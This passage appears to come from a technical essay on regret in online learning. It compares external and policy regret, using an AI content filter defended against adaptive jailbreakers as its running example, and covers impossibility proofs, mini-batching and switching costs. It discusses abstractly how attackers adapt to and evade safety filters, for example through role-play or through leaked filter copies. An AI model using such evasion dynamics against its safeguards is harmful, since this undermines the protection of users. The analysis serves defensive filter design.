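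Drawing a fresh filter for every request keeps the draw hidden. Each attack then fails half the time, and the average loss per attack is 0.5, as promised. But someone who needs only one answer can try again, and at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 31/32. The filter can also block a harmless question and then allow it a minute later, which would baffle honest users.

### Zero regret and three times the loss

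So far attackers have responded to the filter by choosing different attacks, but they may also decide whether to attack at all. Suppose there are two filters, one lenient and one strict, with these losses per round.

| | Heavy attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Strict | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The strict filter refuses many honest users, so its loss is 0.20 even on quiet days. Under heavy attack it stops a few more jailbreaks than the lenient filter, but not enough to make up for the refusals. Attackers come only if the moderator used the lenient filter in the previous round. Perhaps they check each evening which filter is running and stay away if it is the strict one.

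If the moderator uses the lenient filter for 1,000 rounds, the first round is quiet and the other 999 have heavy attacks. The total loss is 0.02 + 999 × 0.60, or about 600. Running the strict filter over the same log would give a loss of about 650. The lenient filter is therefore the best in hindsight, and the moderator's external regret is zero.

If the moderator uses the strict filter throughout, nobody attacks and the total loss is 200. The lenient filter would have lost only 20 on the same 1,000 logged rounds without attacks, so the external regret is 180. By this measure, the moderator did worse than the one who lost 600 but had zero regret.

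Hedge makes the same mistake. The strict filter has a higher loss than the lenient one in both columns of the table, so the gap between their running totals grows every round, whatever the attackers do. With a learning rate tuned for two filters and 1,000 rounds, the probability that Hedge draws the strict filter falls from one half to less than 1% by the end. The table gives approximate expected totals.

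| Moderator | Total loss | Best single filter on the same log | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | 599 | 599 | 0 |
| Hedge | 544 | 535 | 9 |
| Always strict | 200 | 20 | 180 |

Hedge's regret of 9 is within its bound of 18.6. Its average loss of 0.54 is also below the game's minimax value, which is 0.60 because the lenient filter never loses more than that and the strict filter would lose more under attack. Both theorems hold, but the moderator still loses nearly three times as much as it would have by leaving the strict filter on.

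The minimax value is so uninformative here because it is calculated for attackers who always do whatever hurts the moderator most. These attackers don't behave that way, and the moderator could benefit because the strict filter keeps them away. External regret doesn't measure that benefit because it doesn't account for who would have turned up under a different filter.

Arora and colleagues explain the problem by writing the comparator's loss in full. Recall that $f_t$ takes the moderator's choices up to round $t$ and returns that round's loss. Against an adaptive adversary, external regret compares the moderator's loss in round $t$ with

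$$f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}, y)$$

where $X_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}$ are the filters the moderator really used and $y$ is the comparator. This is the loss in what they call a "peculiar situation", in which attackers react to the moderator's real choices while the moderator secretly uses $y$. In our example, it is the loss of a strict filter facing attackers who came because they had seen a lenient one. No moderator who always used the strict filter would ever meet them.

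A moderator can therefore achieve low regret either by reducing its own loss or by increasing the comparators' loss. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that deliberately does the second. It searches for an action to which the adversary always responds by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round, then repeats that action forever. The algorithm incurs nearly the maximum loss, but so does each comparator, so its regret never exceeds a constant.

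For a moderator, such an action might be using a filter whose refusal messages explain exactly which rule a prompt broke. Suppose attackers could use those explanations to write prompts that beat every available filter by the next day. After a year of using this filter, the moderator would have lost about 364 out of a possible 365. Every other filter would have lost about as much on the same logged prompts, so an auditor who looked only at external regret would find nothing wrong.

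This can happen without anyone cheating. In the lenient-and-strict example, Hedge follows its ordinary rule and draws in attackers, who raise the strict filter's total on the log from 200 to about 600. The moderator's dashboard would show the strict filter doing worse than the lenient one every day, and I would expect a careful engineering team to switch the strict filter off.

Arora and colleagues propose an alternative, policy regret, which compares the moderator's loss with what the best fixed filter would have lost if the attackers had been responding to that filter.

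### Comparators in two applied papers

Two 2026 papers on related problems show how easily a proof can fail to keep to the comparator chosen in the definition. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies a regulator who freezes suspicious transfers between banks. The launderers in its model see which accounts the regulator froze, work out the risk score at which freezing starts, and split their transfers or switch accounts to stay below it.

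The paper defines regret on the transactions that actually occurred, which makes it external regret. Ni and colleagues chose this notion deliberately, citing Arora and colleagues' result that a moderator can't in general guarantee sublinear policy regret against adaptive adversaries. They also assume that launderers respond only after a delay of δ periods. They treat this delay as a limit on the launderers' memory, but it only stops launderers from reacting to the latest freezes. Launderers who react a month late may still remember what happened in the first week.

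Their regret bound is on the order of

$$\sqrt{T|\mathcal{A}| \log |\mathcal{A}|} + \delta T (1-\gamma)^2$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of strategies in the model and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The first term is the familiar one for bandit feedback. The second grows in proportion to T, and with δ = 1 and γ = 0.9 it adds 0.01 per period, times a constant that the bound leaves open, however long the game lasts. For a fixed γ, then, the bound does not establish "no regret" in the usual sense.

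The proof also uses a different comparator from the definition. It measures the alternative policies on "frozen" transactions, those that would have occurred if the launderers had kept their first-period strategy throughout, whereas the definition uses the transactions that really occurred. The frozen comparator also differs from the one in policy regret, because launderers facing another fixed policy would presumably adapt to that policy.

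The simulation is more useful than the theorem for a regulator choosing between policies, because the simulated launderers respond to each policy separately. On the second test day, a fixed threshold scored 0.401 on a standard measure of detection quality, and the proposed mechanism with γ = 0.9 scored 0.464. When the launderers did not adapt, every policy scored 0.469. But the test covers only two days of synthetic data, so the launderers have little time to learn.

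*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a better comparator but simpler attackers. It treats the unpatched flaws in a piece of software as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each one leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The defender decides how much effort to spend on patching, within a budget, and is penalized for changing its policy.

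Here regret is the defender's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best fixed policy, where that policy produces its own queue within each episode. If a policy patches quickly, its expected loss reflects the short queue it produces and the exploits that a short queue prevents. External regret would instead evaluate the policy on the backlog that the actual defender had built up.

This is possible because the attackers follow fixed probabilities. In the paper's examples, attackers exploit flaws faster when the queue is longer, but they don't study the defender or change their methods to evade it. The defender can therefore learn the probabilities from experience and estimate how well another policy would have done. Yun and colleagues prove that the regret grows roughly as √T, but only over a long enough horizon. With ten steps per episode, one factor in the required number of episodes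 is 10⁶. If an episode lasts an hour, as in their test on real data, that factor alone corresponds to 114 years.

When tested on records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software, the learned policy cut the average number of unpatched flaws from 219.9 to 13.0, with a budget of one patch every six minutes. The flaws arrived at the recorded times whatever the defender did. That is reasonable for bugs that an automated testing service finds, since the speed of patching doesn't affect the service's search, but the same replay would be misleading for jailbreaks that people write in response to a filter.

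## Policy regret and the attackers' hypothetical response

Arora and colleagues write policy regret in the same notation as external regret. With $X_t$ as the filter used in round $t$ and $f_t$ as the function that gives that round's loss, the two are

$$\text{External regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}, y)\right]$$

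$$\text{Policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \ldots, X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \ldots, y)$$

External regret and policy regret both subtract the loss of a filter $y$ from the moderator's own expected loss. They differ in the history that comes before each use of $y$. In round 3, external regret uses $f_3(X_1, X_2, y)$, the loss from attackers who have spent two rounds watching the moderator's real filters. Policy regret uses $f_3(y, y, y)$, the loss from attackers who have only ever seen $y$. Oblivious attackers ignore the history, so the two regrets are equal against them.

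If attackers behave partly at random, policy regret compares the moderator with the filter that has the lowest expected loss, which may not be the one that turns out best. Suppose a coin flip decides whether attackers spend the whole year on ciphers or on role-play. One filter loses 0 against ciphers and 100 against role-play, and the other does the reverse. Both have an expected loss of 50, so the comparator's loss is also 50, even though one of them will end the year with a loss of 0 whichever way the coin lands.

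A moderator can calculate external regret from a labelled log, but policy regret depends on how attackers would have reacted to a filter that never ran. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) points out that defining these hypothetical reactions doesn't provide a way to evaluate them. The moderator has to simulate the attackers, as Ni and colleagues did with money launderers, or run the other filter long enough for real attackers to respond.

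### Both regrets on one table

In the lenient-and-strict example, the lenient filter loses 0.02 in a quiet round and 0.60 under attack, while the strict filter loses 0.20 and 0.65. Attackers come only after a round with the lenient filter. The best fixed filter is the strict one, which loses 200 in 1,000 rounds, so policy regret is the moderator's total loss minus 200. The table lists policy regret alongside the earlier figures and includes a moderator who alternates between the filters, starting with the lenient one.

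| Moderator | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | 599 | 0 | 399 |
| Hedge | 544 | 9 | 344 |
| Alternating | 335 | 25 | 135 |
| Always strict | 200 | 180 | 0 |

No way of playing this game keeps both regrets sublinear. Every round with the strict filter adds at least 0.05 to external regret, because the lenient filter would have lost 0.05 less under attack and 0.18 less in a quiet round. Every round with the lenient filter adds at least 0.27 to policy regret. It saves at most 0.18 in that round but brings an attack in the next one, which raises the strict filter's loss by 0.45. (The last round is an exception, since its attack comes too late to count.)

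In 1,000 rounds, at least one of the filters runs 500 times or more. So either external regret is at least 25 or policy regret is at least about 135, and these minimums grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The moderator has to choose which regret to keep low, and here the total losses are a strong reason to choose policy regret.

### Attackers who remember only the first choice

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues proved this in 2012 using an example in which attackers remember a single decision.

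1. The moderator's algorithm picks the first filter with some probabilities. Choose any filter $y$ that it picks with a probability $p$ above zero.
2. Let every filter lose 0 in the first round. From the second round on, let every filter lose 1 per round if the moderator's first choice was $y$, and 0 if it was anything else.
3. The moderator then loses $T - 1$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is $p(T-1)$.
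4. A moderator who used any other filter throughout would have lost 0. Policy regret is therefore at least $p(T-1)$. (The paper rounds this to $pT$.)
5. After the first choice, all filters have the same loss in every round. No filter would have done better on the log, so external regret is exactly zero.

A moderator who never randomises has $p = 1$ for its first choice and loses $T - 1$. One who picks evenly among ten filters has $p = 1/10$, so its policy regret is about 36 over a year of daily rounds. But attackers can also reverse the rule, so that every filter loses 1 a day unless the moderator began with one particular filter. If the attackers choose the filter the algorithm was least likely to pick, the moderator begins with the wrong one at least 90% of the time and loses at least about 328 in expectation. Full feedback wouldn't help, because the first choice determines these losses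 and is made before any feedback arrives.

de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had given a similar example with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and the learner wins if the choices differ. The opponent fixes a secret sequence of, say, ten choices and plays at random for ten rounds. If the learner's first ten choices happen to match the sequence, the opponent plays tails forever, and the learner can win every round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random and the learner breaks even on average. A learner who guesses at random has one chance in 1,024 of getting the sequence right, and it can't try again.

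Later papers found the same obstacle in other settings. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proved a linear lower bound for games in which each move also changes the situation both players face. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) showed that the obstacle remains even when the other player isn't hostile. No algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner is sure to cooperate with some fixed strategy.

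The first choice in the theorem could be any decision the moderator can't take back. Suppose a company must decide at launch whether to keep its filter on its own servers or ship it inside a phone app. Anyone can extract a shipped filter and test prompts on it without risking a ban. Suppose also that every later filter is similar enough to the first that a stolen copy stays useful. After a leak, every filter then has a daily loss of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

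After a year, the company that shipped its filter has a total loss of about 182 instead of 36, so its policy regret is about 146. Its external regret is zero because every other filter would have done just as badly on the logged attacks.

### Low policy regret can mean high external regret

A moderator with low policy regret need not have low external regret, as the lenient-and-strict table shows, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves a general theorem about this conflict. Its example uses payoffs instead of losses, so higher numbers are better. We will call the two options in the example the regular filter and the reserve filter.

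| Filters in the previous two rounds | Payoff of regular now | Payoff of reserve now |
|---|---|---|
| Regular both times | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any other combination | 0 | 0 |

Suppose attackers get used to the regular filter. The reserve filter then surprises them, but they stay alert until they have seen the regular filter twice in a row. Using the regular filter every round gives the moderator a reward of 1/2 per round, while switching to the reserve filter after two regular rounds in a row gives 1 and then 0 for the next two rounds.

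Over 900 rounds, a moderator who always uses the regular filter earns about 450, which is the most anyone can earn. On that moderator's log, though, the reserve filter would have earned 1 in nearly every round, so the external regret is about 450. A moderator who cycles through regular, regular, reserve earns only 300. This moderator has no external regret, because they used the reserve filter every time it would have earned 1, but their policy regret is about 150.

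Every strategy faces this conflict. Let $a$ be the number of rounds in which the moderator earned 1/2. The reserve filter would have earned 1 in each of them, so external regret is at least $a/2$. Each payoff of 1 comes with two rounds that have no payoff, so the moderator's total is at most $a/2 + (T-a)/3$. Using the regular filter throughout would earn about $T/2$, so policy regret is at least about $(T-a)/6$. If $a$ is sublinear, policy regret is linear, and if $a$ grows in proportion to $T$, external regret is linear.

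According to the paper's proof, sublinear external regret forces a policy regret of about $T/2$. The three-round cycle shows that the correct figure is $T/6$, which is still linear, so the theorem holds. The payoffs above come from the paper's appendix. The version in the main text also rewards repeating the reserve filter, and under it a moderator could keep both regrets low by using each filter for two rounds at a time.

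### Opponents who change slowly

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues doubt that such sequences arise in practice. They argue that a real opponent usually pursues its own payoff instead of trying to maximise the learner's regret. They therefore consider two players who both use "stable" algorithms with sublinear external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last $m$ moves hardly changes its probabilities. If $S(T)$ bounds the sum of those changes over $T$ rounds, and $R(T)$ is the player's external regret, then

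$$\mathbb{E}[\text{policy regret}] \le \lVert P \rVert\, S(T) + R(T)$$

where $\lVert P \rVert$ measures the size of the player's payoff table and equals 1 for the cipher and role-play table. The proof starts from external regret and then lets the opponent react to the comparator for $m$ rounds. A stable opponent barely reacts, so the comparator's payoff barely changes.

Hedge and EXP3 are stable, with $S(T)$ of about $m\sqrt{T}$, provided that $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. One round shifts Hedge's probabilities by roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, so $m$ rounds shift them by about $m/\sqrt{T}$. With $m = 7$, the stability term is 0.007 per round over a million rounds, but 0.37 per round over a year of daily rounds.

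The theorem uses a weaker comparator than the original definition of policy regret. In each round, the comparator is what would have happened if the moderator had switched to $y$ for only the last $m$ rounds. This makes no difference if the attackers' behavior depends only on those rounds, but the behavior of stable attackers like Hedge depends on the whole game.

Suppose the attackers in the lenient-and-strict example use Hedge to decide whether to attack. They gain 0.5 from attacking the lenient filter, lose 0.5 from attacking the strict one, and get 0 if they stay away. If the moderator always uses the strict filter, they attack about 19 times in 1,000 rounds before giving up, and the moderator loses about 208. If it always uses the lenient filter, it loses about 589. By the original definition, the lenient moderator's policy regret is about 380.

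With $m = 7$, the moderator has zero policy regret under the theorem's definition. A week of the strict filter isn't enough to discourage attackers who have had hundreds of good rounds, so the strict filter appears to lose more than 600. Both players meet the theorem's conditions and have low regret, as the theorem guarantees, but the moderator loses nearly three times as much as it needed to.

Self-interest doesn't imply stability either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated game, the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 a round each, compared with 0.2 if both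 defect. Neither could do better in the long run by changing strategy alone, so tit-for-tat is compatible with self-interest. But both players have external regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds, because defecting would have earned more against the other player's recorded moves. Tit-for-tat isn't stable, since a single move by one player completely changes the other's next move.

Jailbreakers probably resemble tit-for-tat more than Hedge in this respect. They can drop a prompt as soon as the service blocks it, and once someone publishes a working jailbreak, many people can start using it the same day.

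Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, mentions attackers who probe a cybersecurity system as a motivating example, but his positive result requires opponents whose behaviour varies smoothly with the learner's policy. A filter with a sharp threshold makes smooth responses unlikely. If a jailbreak scores 0.495 and the moderator lowers the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.49, the jailbreak goes from always working to never working, which gives its users a strong reason to switch to another one.

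A large population of attackers could still change its behavior gradually if its members notice the moderator's changes at different times, but there are no public data on this. The 2018 theorem also requires the attackers to have sublinear external regret, which fits poorly with an attacker who wants one dangerous answer and stops after getting it.

Liu and colleagues criticise the stability assumption for making opponents insensitive to recent history. They instead assume that opponents gradually forget the distant past. They prove that sublinear regret, under their more demanding version of policy regret, requires opponents to have imperfect memory. A short memory may not be enough, because players can record old events in their recent actions. Jailbreakers can do this with a public archive, even if each reads only today's posts.

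### Whether the comparison is fair

In the impossibility proof, the moderator makes its disastrous choice before it has any information, and it is compared with a filter that happened to be right. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo object to judging algorithms this way. They argue that in some environments every non-trivial learning algorithm must make "fatal mistakes", so making one doesn't show that the algorithm is bad.

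This is a good objection to using policy regret to grade update rules, but it doesn't make the losses any less real. In the app example, about 146 is at stake in the launch decision, as measured by policy regret. The impossibility theorem shows that no way of choosing later filters can protect the company, so it has to investigate before it ships. For example, it could give testers a private copy of the filter and see how much that helps them.

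The objection also doesn't excuse the moderator who always used the lenient filter. Attackers in the original example looked only at the previous round, so the moderator would have discovered the strict filter's advantage by trying it for a few days.

Policy regret can grow linearly even when no mistake is fatal. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary who calculates EXP3's current probabilities and sets each filter's loss equal to its probability. EXP3 keeps shifting probability away from the most likely filter until it chooses evenly among them. With ten filters, it then loses about 0.1 per round forever. If the moderator had always used one filter, the probability the adversary calculated for that filter would have kept falling, and the average loss would have fallen towards zero.

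### Mistakes that the moderator can undo

De Farias and Megiddo propose a comparator that doesn't depend on having made the right first move. Restated for losses, a filter can achieve the value $\mu$ if, whatever has happened so far, its expected average loss over the next $s$ rounds is at most

$$\mu + \frac{c}{s^{\tau}}$$

where $c$ and $\tau$ are positive constants. The strict filter achieves 0.20 in the original example. At worst it starts with one attack, left over from a round with the lenient filter, so its average is at most $0.20 + 0.45/s$. The always-lenient moderator loses 0.60 a round, so even by this more forgiving standard it falls short by 0.40.

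In the app example, the history may include a leak, so the best value any filter can achieve is 0.5. The company that shipped its filter loses 0.5 a day and now meets the standard. But a company that never leaked anything and lost 0.5 a day through carelessness would also meet it, because the definition has to allow for every possible history. A comparator that starts from the moderator's actual history avoids this problem. The 2018 definition uses such a comparator, but it must then give attackers enough rounds to react.

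De Farias and Megiddo call an opponent "flexible" if its response to each strategy settles to an average that doesn't depend on earlier play. Against flexible opponents, their algorithm does as well in the long run as the best available strategy would have done if used throughout. It tries each strategy for several rounds in a row, and for longer each time it returns to that strategy. In the original lenient-and-strict example, a one-day trial is misleading, because the strict filter loses 0.65 on its first day after the lenient one, while the lenient filter loses 0.02 on its first day after the strict one. Over three days the strict filter does better, with an average loss of 0.35 against the lenient filter's 0.41.

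Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask more generally when a learner can make up for its mistakes. They call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average remains achievable after any finite series of actions. For the average to settle at that value, they also require fast recovery, meaning that the loss from catching up after $k$ bad rounds grows more slowly than $k$. One strategy can then achieve the best long-run average in every environment on a countable list, without knowing in advance which one it faces. They also prove that no strategy succeeds in every environment on a particular list where the loss from catching up is as large as $k$.

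Attackers who use Hedge fail the condition for fast recovery. After $k$ rounds with the lenient filter, it takes about $k$ rounds with the strict one to cancel what they have learned, and the moderator incurs up to 0.45 extra loss in each. The 2018 theorem works for these attackers because they react slowly, but this also makes them slow to leave. Recovery is much easier with attackers who check only the previous round's filter, because one strict round is enough.

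A leak may also be recoverable. If the company could train an unrelated filter within seven weeks and make the stolen copy useless, the leak would add about 20 to the total loss, however many years followed. If no replacement ever helps, the environment isn't recoverable. For such environments, Ryabko and Hutter promise only the best average that remains achievable after the worst possible history, which in the app example is a loss of 0.5 a day.

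## Attackers with limited memory and the cost of learning against them

The impossibility proof relies on attackers who never forget the moderator's first choice. If attackers respond only to the current filter and the m filters before it, mini-batching, a small change to a standard algorithm, keeps policy regret sublinear. Arora and colleagues proved this in the same 2012 paper.

### Holding each filter for several rounds

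Mini-batching splits the T rounds into batches of τ rounds each. It works with any algorithm that has an external regret guarantee under bandit feedback, such as EXP3.

1. EXP3 draws a filter.
2. The moderator uses that filter for all τ rounds, and EXP3 receives no feedback in the meantime.
3. At the end of the batch, the moderator gives EXP3 a single number, the average loss over the τ rounds.
4. EXP3 updates its probabilities as if one round had passed.

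The lenient-and-strict example shows why this helps. The lenient filter loses less on any single day, but the strict filter loses less over batches of only two days. This table gives the average daily loss over a batch.

| Filter in the previous batch | Lenient for two days | Strict for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Strict | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The strict filter has the lower average in both rows, even when leftover attacks arrive on its first day, so an algorithm that is given only these averages learns to choose it.

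The general bound compares the moderator with one who used some filter y throughout.

1. EXP3 makes T/τ choices. If R(J) is its bound on external regret after J rounds, the batch averages exceed those of y by at most R(T/τ) in total. Each average covers τ rounds, so the excess in ordinary rounds is at most τR(T/τ).
2. External regret evaluates y against attackers who remember the moderator's real choices. In the first m rounds of a batch, their memory still includes earlier filters, which can add at most 1 per round to y's loss. After that they would remember only y, as policy regret requires. The correction is at most m per batch, or Tm/τ over all the batches.
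3. If τ doesn't divide T evenly, the leftover rounds at the end add at most τ.

Adding these up gives, for any τ greater than m,

$$\text{policy regret} \le \tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer batches shrink the middle term because the attackers' memory of earlier filters affects a smaller share of each batch. But they increase the first term because EXP3 updates less often.

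### What this guarantees over a year

For EXP3, Arora and colleagues use the bound $R(J) = \sqrt{7JN \ln N}$, which is about 12.7√J for ten filters. Suppose the moderator chooses a filter every day for a year and attackers remember a week, so T = 365 and m = 7. The shortest batch the theorem allows is eight days, which also gives the lowest bound:

$$686 + 319 + 8 = 1{,}013$$

The moderator can't lose more than 365 in a year, so this bound guarantees nothing. The tighter EXP3 bound from the earlier section, with batches of 11 days, lowers the total to about 673, which is still above 365.

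The paper's recommended batch length is $(T / 7N \ln N)^{1/3}$, which doesn't depend on m. With ten filters, it exceeds seven days only once T reaches about 55,000, or 151 years of daily choices. Until then, the recommended batches are too short for the theorem to apply.

If the moderator knows m and picks the best batch length, the average excess per round is at most about

$$3\left(\frac{7N \ln N}{4} \cdot \frac{m}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

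For ten filters and m = 7, this falls to 0.1 when T is about 7.6 million and each batch lasts 210 rounds. A moderator who chooses a filter once a day would need about 21,000 years to complete that many rounds.

A moderator who knows m can also leave the first m rounds of each batch out of the average. EXP3 then receives losses only from rounds in which attackers remember just the current filter, so a guarantee against oblivious attackers is enough. The moderator still incurs the losses in the omitted rounds, so the middle term of the bound remains.

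Counting requests instead of days doesn't improve the bound. With a million requests a day, both T and m are multiplied by a million. The formula depends only on the ratio m/T, so the bound on average excess loss stays at 2.78 per round, which is uninformative because losses can't exceed 1.

When attackers start over each day, the guarantee is worse if each round is a request instead of a day. With days as rounds, the attackers are oblivious, and EXP3's ordinary regret bound is 0.66 per day. With requests as rounds, their memory m can be as high as 999,999, and mini-batching gives a bound of about 1.4 per request.

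### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues worked out how fast policy regret must grow against different kinds of attackers. The table gives the best achievable rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Attackers | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a cost for each change of filter | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of one round | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
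| Memory of two or more rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

The paper left the exact rate for a memory of one round under full feedback as an open question.

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. To cut the average excess to a tenth, the moderator needs 100 times as many rounds at the √T rate and 1,000 times as many at the T^(2/3) rate. If the attacker has unlimited memory, adding rounds doesn't reduce the average excess.

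The rates describe how fast regret grows and can mislead about its size. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a lower bound of T^(2/3)/40, which is 250 for a million rounds but only about 1.3 for a year of daily choices. So their theorem doesn't show that a year is too short to learn anything.

A simple example gives a larger minimum for one year. Suppose nine of ten filters always lose 1 a day. The remaining filter loses 1 a day for the first seven days in a row that the moderator uses it, and 0 from the eighth day on. This could happen if attackers rely on what they learned from the previous week's filters, and this is the only filter from which they learn nothing. The moderator doesn't know which filter it is.

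The moderator can find the right filter only by running each one for eight days. On average, it tries 4.5 wrong filters first, so it loses 36 more than if it had used the right filter all year, or about 0.1 a day. If the right filter is equally likely to be any of the ten, no method of choosing can do better. Full feedback would save at most one day per trial, because the moderator can't tell from the log how the attackers would have behaved after a week of another filter.

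Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm for bandit feedback that sets time aside for trials of this kind. It divides the game into long epochs. In each epoch it tests every filter by running a base filter for m + 1 rounds, then the filter under test for m + 1 rounds, and comparing the final losses of the two runs, so that general changes in traffic mostly cancel out. In the remaining rounds it uses a filter chosen by Hedge. With ten filters and m = 7, the tests take 160 rounds per epoch, so a year of daily choices fits two epochs and leaves 45 days for using the results.

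### Why the moderator has to switch to learn

The proof of the T^(2/3) rate uses only two filters and a penalty of 1 for each switch between them. The attackers are oblivious and set the losses in advance as follows.

1. Filter A's loss follows a random walk. Each day's loss is the previous day's plus a random step with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Filter B's loss is always filter A's loss plus or minus a small fixed gap of T^(−1/3). A coin toss before the first day decides whether B is better or worse.

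While a moderator stays with one filter, the losses follow a random walk that looks the same whether that filter is the better or the worse one. The moderator gets evidence only by switching, because the loss then changes by the random step plus or minus the gap between the filters. The step is usually much larger than the gap, so one switch reveals very little. Detecting a gap of size ε among steps of size 1 takes about 1/ε² switches, which is T^(2/3) when ε = T^(-1/3).

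With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the moderator needs about 10,000 switches to detect it, which add 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it can't tell which filter is better and may use the worse one throughout, which also adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The proof sets the gap at T^(−1/3) to make these two losses equal. The moderator would need fewer switches to detect a larger gap, and would lose less by using the worse filter if the gap were smaller.

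This construction fails with full feedback, because the moderator would see both filters' losses every day and know at once which was better. The table therefore shows √T for switching costs with full feedback. If each change of filter disrupts developers, the moderator has a good reason to label its traffic and test candidate filters in shadow mode instead of live.

But a memory of two rounds is enough to remove the benefit of full feedback. Attackers can give every filter the same loss today, equal to the loss the moderator would have had yesterday in the game with switching costs. That loss depends on yesterday's filter and on whether it differed from the one before, so the attackers need to remember two rounds. Full feedback then shows the moderator the same number for every filter. The moderator needs to know how today's loss would have changed if it had used another filter yesterday,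 and full feedback doesn't include that.

A similar problem arises if attackers study a filter one day and use what they learned the next day. Shadow testing can show which candidate filter would have blocked today's attacks, but not which one attackers would have learned less from yesterday.

In this proof the random walk can drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. After a million steps, it is typically about 1,000 from where it started. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) fixes this with a different random walk, in which each day's loss is a random step away from the loss on some earlier day, not necessarily the day before. The earlier day's number is found by writing the current day's number in binary and changing the last 1 to a 0. Day 180 is 10110100, so its loss is a random step from the loss on day 176, which is 10110000. The chain then goes back through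 days 160 and 128 to day 0.

The loss on day 180 is a sum of four random steps instead of 180. Over a million rounds, no loss contains more than 20 steps, so small steps can keep the losses between 0 and 1. Switching still reveals little, because at most 20 of the links between days cross any given moment. The resulting minimum regret for N filters grows as N^(1/3)T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and mini-batching achieves this rate.

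Dekel and colleagues also show that an adversary can force any algorithm with regret of order √T in the ordinary bandit problem to switch actions in nearly a constant fraction of rounds. A moderator who adopts EXP3 for its √T guarantee might therefore change filters almost every day, which developers would find hard to work with.

The guarantee is much better if losses vary independently from round to round, as the complaints of ordinary users perhaps do. Here Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe an algorithm that tries each filter for one long block of rounds, drops those that are clearly worse, and repeats with longer blocks. A million rounds take five stages, so with ten filters the algorithm switches at most 50 times, and its regret is only slightly above √T.

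### Attackers who follow a fixed rule

More recent papers recover √T regret by assuming more about how attackers react. In the random-walk proof, losses keep changing for reasons unrelated to the moderator. If attackers instead follow one rule for the whole game, whatever the moderator learns about them stays true, and the moderator can learn enough by changing its filter only a few times.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora study games in which each round is an episode with several steps. For a moderator, an episode could be a conversation, and a policy would assign an action to every possible situation at each turn. If a conversation has five turns, each turn can present one of ten situations, and the moderator can allow, block or escalate, there are 3⁵⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²³.

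They prove that a fixed rule isn't enough when there are so many policies. Even if attackers respond only to the current policy, the attackers' responses to different policies may be unrelated, so trying one policy reveals nothing about the others. Regret can then grow in proportion to T until the number of conversations approaches the number of policies.

To solve this, the paper assumes that attackers are "consistent". If two policies treat a situation in the same way, attackers behave identically in that situation, however much the policies differ elsewhere. The moderator then has at most 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 responses to learn, and the paper gives algorithms with regret of order √T.

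Jailbreakers are unlikely to be consistent. Someone whose direct question about chemistry is blocked may ask for the same information as part of a story, so stricter treatment of direct questions changes the requests that arrive as fiction. Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend the consistency assumption for opponents who pursue their own interests, "and not simply a malicious adversary", but a jailbreaker who switches to fiction is also pursuing their own interests.

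Rare situations also weaken the bound when attackers remember earlier policies, because it then contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest chance of reaching any situation that can arise. In the first section's example, about one request in 500 was a jailbreak. If that were the rarest situation, the factor would be about 22.

Arora's 2026 paper covers games in which the learner sees only part of what is going on. The algorithm works in epochs.

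1. Find all the models of the game and the opponent that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.
2. Choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the most favourable of these models.
3. Run that policy for a few warm-up episodes and discard the data, so that the opponent has time to adjust.
4. Keep the policy for up to 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on. After each episode, check whether the data contradict the chosen model, and end the epoch early if they do.

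The check in step 4 is essential because, without it, the algorithm could commit to a policy based on a wrong model and keep it for much of the game.

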